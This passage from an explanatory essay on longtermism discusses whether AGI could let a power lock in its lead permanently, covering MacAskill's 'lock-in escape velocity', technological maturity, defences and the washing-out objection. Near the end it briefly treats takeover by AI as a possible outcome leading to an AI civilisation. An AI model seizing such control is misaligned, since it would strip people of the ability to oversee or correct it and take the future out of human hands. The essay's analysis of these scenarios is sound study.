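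The plan needs AI that reliably does what its makers intend and a power strong enough to put that AI in charge of the world. Goldstein and Salib doubt that such a power will emerge from liberal democracies. No institution has ever had uncontested military and economic dominance. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent it. Groups that disagree can already bind themselves through contracts and laws, and may see no reason to accept a permanent bargain.

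These are good reasons to doubt that a democracy would choose lock-in, but they apply less to a dictatorship or a small group that seized power in a coup. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi adds that the absence of a world government so far is limited evidence about the future, because the necessary technology did not exist for most of history.

Rivals could also use AGI to enforce a treaty. Each would build its military AI to obey the terms, so a follower that was gaining strength could guarantee that it would not exploit that strength later. This would remove the commitment problem that can lead to preventive war, but both sides would have to trust the software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write inspection software for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to look correct but secretly give false results. The winning program could count an object as a warhead when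 it contained very little nuclear material.

### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill thinks a ruler could start making their power permanent before any of this technology exists. If the leaders of a world government could very probably hold on to power for ten years, they could use that time to make another twenty years very likely, and those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because each period of control lets the leaders secure a longer one.

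If each stage has a 5 percent chance of failure, the government has a 60 percent chance of surviving the first ten stages, which together last 10,230 years. It has a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty stages, or about ten million years. If it faced the same 5 percent risk every ten years, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.6 percent. The argument therefore depends on each stage being much longer than the last but no riskier.

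MacAskill gives the founding of the United States as a possible example. The founders wrote values into the constitution that have lasted, in modified form, for more than 250 years. If the United States builds superintelligence first and the institutions that follow enforce those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future without knowing anything about AI.

The same process could also give people more time to think. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, imagines the leading country pausing AI development for a month and using that time to decide whether to extend the pause. ("Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on course for a nearly ideal future.) Jacob Watts objected in a comment that people who pause to reflect may change their minds about what they want, whereas the rulers in the first example want power throughout. There is therefore less reason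 to expect each pause to lead to a longer one.

Rulers can change their minds too, but MacAskill argues that they would usually still want power, because it helps with almost any goal. Some might even think they have a duty to keep it, because they fear a fascist regime would otherwise take over.

### The end of invention

New technology has often overturned existing powers. MacAskill and others use "technological maturity" to mean the point at which a society has discovered essentially everything it can. After that point, no new invention could disrupt it.

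Technological maturity would help followers because the frontier would stop moving. In the earlier Nelson–Phelps example, the follower that had settled at 71 percent of the frontier would reach 95 percent about 35 years after the frontier stopped.

But it would also help anyone who already held power, because no new weapon or industry could threaten their position. If the leader has claimed most resources or established unbreakable rules before followers gain equal technology, catching up will come too late to change much. If followers catch up first, the lasting result could be a balance among several powers.

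Assadi describes how a way of life could become permanent without anyone planning it. Farming spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, because it fed larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. The industrial revolution later transformed farming societies. If technology stopped advancing, there might be no further revolution, and whichever practices were most competitive then could dominate indefinitely.

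### What could keep leads temporary

History's constant upheaval is the simplest reason to doubt that any lead will be permanent. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the world. Even a million-year world government would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth will remain habitable. MacAskill replies that this upheaval had causes, such as death, rebellion, foreign rivals and new inventions, and that future technology could remove most of them.

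Strong defences could keep several powers independent. Nuclear weapons already protect much poorer states such as North Korea, but that protection would end if the leading power learned to block the missiles. Past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, ended when attackers found ways around them.

A permanent defensive advantage would protect followers from conquest, but it might also preserve inequality, because nobody could take the territory the leader had already claimed. The first division of star systems could therefore matter far more than later changes in strength.

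Weaker states can also form a coalition, though the record of balancing against strong states is mixed. Assadi points out that states can cooperate without a world government, as they did to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But under that agreement, no state risked losing its independence if another cheated.

Finally, a leader might choose not to make its position permanent. The United States showed some restraint after 1945, but some rulers have tried hard to eliminate their opponents. MacAskill gives the example of the Albigensian Crusade, launched by Pope Innocent III against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe.

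### How much this century could settle

MacAskill also uses these possible routes to permanence as his main reply to the "washing out" objection to longtermism. An effect escapes the objection only if it depends on events that could have gone differently, lasts for a large part of civilisation's future, and predictably changes the expected value of that future. A permanent lead could meet the first two conditions but fail the third if nobody could tell which rival's victory would be better.

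Many people who accept the objection make an exception for human extinction. In a Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably develop a civilisation. He also thinks there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would therefore mostly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. Someone who expected all these civilisations to be equally good might value preventing extinction about 75 percent less than they otherwise would.

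The same is true of a takeover by AI, which would probably result in an AI civilisation. Calling that outcome worse requires judging how good different civilisations are. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think people could make that judgement but couldn't compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the square of the typical spread of outcomes. An average fall of a third could mean that the century has a one-in-three chance of settling the future's value completely and otherwise settles nothing, or that it is certain to narrow the typical spread by 18 percent.

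The estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. MacAskill cites Metaculus forecasts that give AGI a 77 percent chance of arriving by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100. He thinks AGI would more likely than not cause explosive growth in technology and industry. He also expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, and thinks it fairly likely that some of those in power would try to keep that power indefinitely. Someone who expects technology to spread quickly or rivals to restrain each other should choose a lower figure.

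Even some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is underdeveloped. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and says that his main discussion of it was not very thorough.
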